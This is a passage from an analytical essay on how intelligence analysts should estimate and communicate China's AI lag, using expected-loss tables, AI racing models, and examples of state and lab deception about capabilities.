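Missing a real Chinese lead often does far more harm than a false alarm. Officials should weigh that harm against the downsides of acting when they decide what to do, rather than let the worst case set the estimate, as many would argue it should.

Suppose a close Chinese follower would cause a loss of 10 (in any unit), and a hedge costing 1, perhaps paying hospitals to fix their software early, would prevent it. The hedge is worth buying if the probability of a close follower is above 10 percent, because the expected loss is then more than 1. The planning case has a 15 percent chance, which is enough. Suppose another way to prevent the same loss, perhaps cancelling safety tests so that American labs can move faster, would itself cause a loss of 5. It is worth doing only if the probability is above 50 percent.

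| | Hedge costing 1 | Step costing 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Worth buying above | 10% | 50% |
| Expected gain at the honest 15% | 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 | 1.5 − 5 = −3.5 |
| Apparent gain if the analyst says 60% | 6 − 1 = 5 | 6 − 5 = 1 |
| Decision that the inflated figure changes | None | Officials buy it and lose 3.5 on average |

Officials would buy the hedge even with the uninflated estimate. Inflating it changes only one decision, and makes that decision worse. An analyst who lowers the estimate to 5 percent for fear of sounding alarmist also does damage, because this will talk officials out of a hedge they should buy.

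If the loss were 100 instead of 10, the step costing 5 would be worth taking at any probability above 5 percent, so the uninflated estimate of 15 percent would justify it. An unlikely worst case can therefore rightly drive policy. Officials should then say that they are insuring against a 15 percent risk, so that others can check both the probability and the size of the loss.

The loss depends on what officials are protecting. A few months' warning matters a great deal to a hospital, but The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* argues that a lead of a few months means almost nothing for the armed forces, which take years to turn new technology into a battlefield advantage. Expensive steps may also carry risks that the table leaves out, because a government that speeds up can make the technology itself more dangerous.

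### What racing models add

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents one of several mathematical models of how beliefs about a rival affect safety. In it, teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is capability minus safety, and the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Hostility between teams also runs from 0 to 1, and at 1 a team regards a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster.

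If every team knows every capability, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the hostility, up to a maximum of 1. A small lead therefore means little safety. With two fully hostile teams and a maximum capability of 2, the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

- Nobody knows any capability, including their own: 0 percent.
- Each team knows only its own: 33 percent.
- Everyone knows everything: 42 percent.

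Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information can be dangerous, though their results show that open information can be safer than private knowledge when hostility is low.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the race, so the stronger country doesn't always win. With open information, countries that learn they are far apart compete less, and those that learn they are close cut corners. The first effect is larger, making open information safer than private information, unless the race is highly "decisive", meaning that a small advantage almost guarantees victory.

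These models don't directly describe an inflated estimate, because nobody in them has a systematically wrong belief. But the formula from Armstrong and colleagues can illustrate the effect. Suppose the leader's true lead is 0.6 and hostility is 1. With a correct estimate, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40 percent. If it thinks its lead is only 0.2, it chooses 0.2, and the chance doubles to 80 percent. Overestimating the lead is dangerous too. If the true lead is 0.2 but the leader believes it is 0.6, it moves too slowly and loses to a rival that, at full hostility, takes no precautions. The chance of disaster is then 100 percent, compared with 80 percent under a correct estimate.

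The models can't show how dangerous the real competition is, because nobody has measured its hostility or decisiveness, and both models assume a single prize and a fixed trade-off between safety and speed. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that when rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. Officials therefore need to judge a rival's hostility as well as its capability.

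Agencies still have reason to estimate China's capabilities, despite the result that ignorance is safest, because officials without an estimate would take their beliefs about China from headlines and company executives. *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* (Vagle, 2026) argues that people who expect China to win if America slows down are misreading China's capabilities. Officials need an honest estimate to test that claim.

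### Deception and secrecy

A rival may deliberately mislead analysts by exaggerating its strength as well as by hiding it. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". Emery-Xu and colleagues think he hoped the Americans would believe they were far behind and back down. The Americans built missiles instead, and by 1961 they had 40 to the Soviets' 4. South Africa hid its strength, assembling its first nuclear weapon in secret in 1979 and building five more by 1990, without provoking a race.

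ODNI's rule on sources already covers deception. For AI, analysts can mark which evidence the rival controls and redo the estimate without it. A lab can weaken a model before release or hold back a better one, but it can't easily inflate the results of released weights on unpublished problems. Claims about chips, schedules and unreleased models are much easier to fake. A lab that admits it is behind can still understate the gap. DeepSeek acknowledged a gap of three to six months when it released V4, according to The Cipher Brief, but CAISI estimated about eight months.

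An analyst who suspects a hidden model should assign it a probability. If there is a 20 percent chance that a Chinese lab is holding back a model three months ahead of its released one, the expected lag shrinks by 0.6 months (0.2 × 3). Assuming the hidden model exists would shrink it by three months. This calculation belongs in a separate, probably classified estimate that counts unreleased models on both sides.

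Poor evidence caused by a rival's secrecy justifies a wider range rather than a refusal to give any estimate. It justifies moving the middle of the range only if there is some sign of what the rival is hiding.

### Officials who dislike numbers

Some officials find probabilities unhelpful, yet many of them already quote a lag in months. Their real objection may be to ranges and dissents, which make a number harder to use in an argument. An analyst can put the estimate and the planning case in one sentence, so that anyone who quotes it in full passes on both: "China's best model will probably be about seven months behind at the end of 2027, with roughly a one-in-seven chance that it is within three months."

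Other critics will call the numbers falsely precise, as single figures often are. Scaling01's trend for Moonshot alone reaches 161 points on 23 December 2026, more than ten weeks before the trend for all Chinese models. Neither date means much without its range. Writing "seven months, probably between two and twelve" avoids implying such precision, and rounding to whole months makes the uncertainty clearer.

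Giving the estimate only in words wouldn't make the analyst any less uncertain, and it could hide information officials need. On the American scale, "very unlikely" covers 5 to 20 percent. The hedge in the example is worth buying at 15 percent but not at 8, so an official who reads only "very unlikely" can't tell whether to buy it.
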